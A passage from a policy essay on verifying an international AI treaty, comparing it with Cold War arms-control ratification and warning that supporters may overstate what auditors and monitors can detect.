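Hafemeister's remedy was to brief politicians early. He had worked on the ratification of START I, the Threshold Test Ban and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and concluded that presenting technical issues early "greatly reduces their politicization" in the final stage. His experience deserves some weight, but the Senate approved all three treaties as the Cold War was ending or soon after, so it might have approved them without the briefings.

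The 1999 vote partly supports him, because early briefings worked, though for Kyl's side. An official who briefs Congress on AI early should therefore expect opponents to do the same. It would help if both sides had to respond to the same independent test results.

### Promising too much

Supporters of an AI treaty can also misuse verification by exaggerating what it can do. They may be tempted to describe promising research as a finished system, much as some supporters of arms control claimed during the Cold War that satellites could read Soviet licence plates.

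*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) answers sceptics who want technology that makes a deal with China cheat-proof. It proposes that the two countries instead give auditors comprehensive access to major AI companies. Auditors can question staff and read records without waiting for new chips or sensors. But Chatham House says Beijing cannot accept such access, and auditors at the major companies might never see a secret military project.

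The title also promises more than other supporters have claimed. In their July statement, the employees asked the government to help develop the necessary tools, which implies that the tools did not yet exist. Harack and colleagues thought that verifying compliance with rules for data centres would take years of preparation.

Supporters sometimes leave the difficult terms undefined. Sanders's proposal for a global pause does not say how long it would last or what would allow development to resume, according to The Rundown AI's *Sanders takes his global AI pause proposal to Fox News*. Monitors cannot check compliance with rules that nobody has written, so opponents are entitled to ask for those rules, whatever their motives.

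Supporters would also help opponents by exaggerating how well the treaty could be verified. If they promise that no one could cheat, they adopt the impossible standard themselves, and a single plausible way to hide a small training run would prove them wrong. President Clinton's zero-yield test ban had a similar weakness. Supporters would be safer saying what size of violation monitors would probably miss and why they think the treaty is still worth having.

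The temptation to overstate might be greatest after a disaster. Chatham House thinks that lasting rules for AI may come only in response to a crisis, when governments would be in a hurry and the public would want reassurance. The Soviet Union hid an enormous weapons programme under the Biological Weapons Convention, which shows how a treaty with weak verification can fail.
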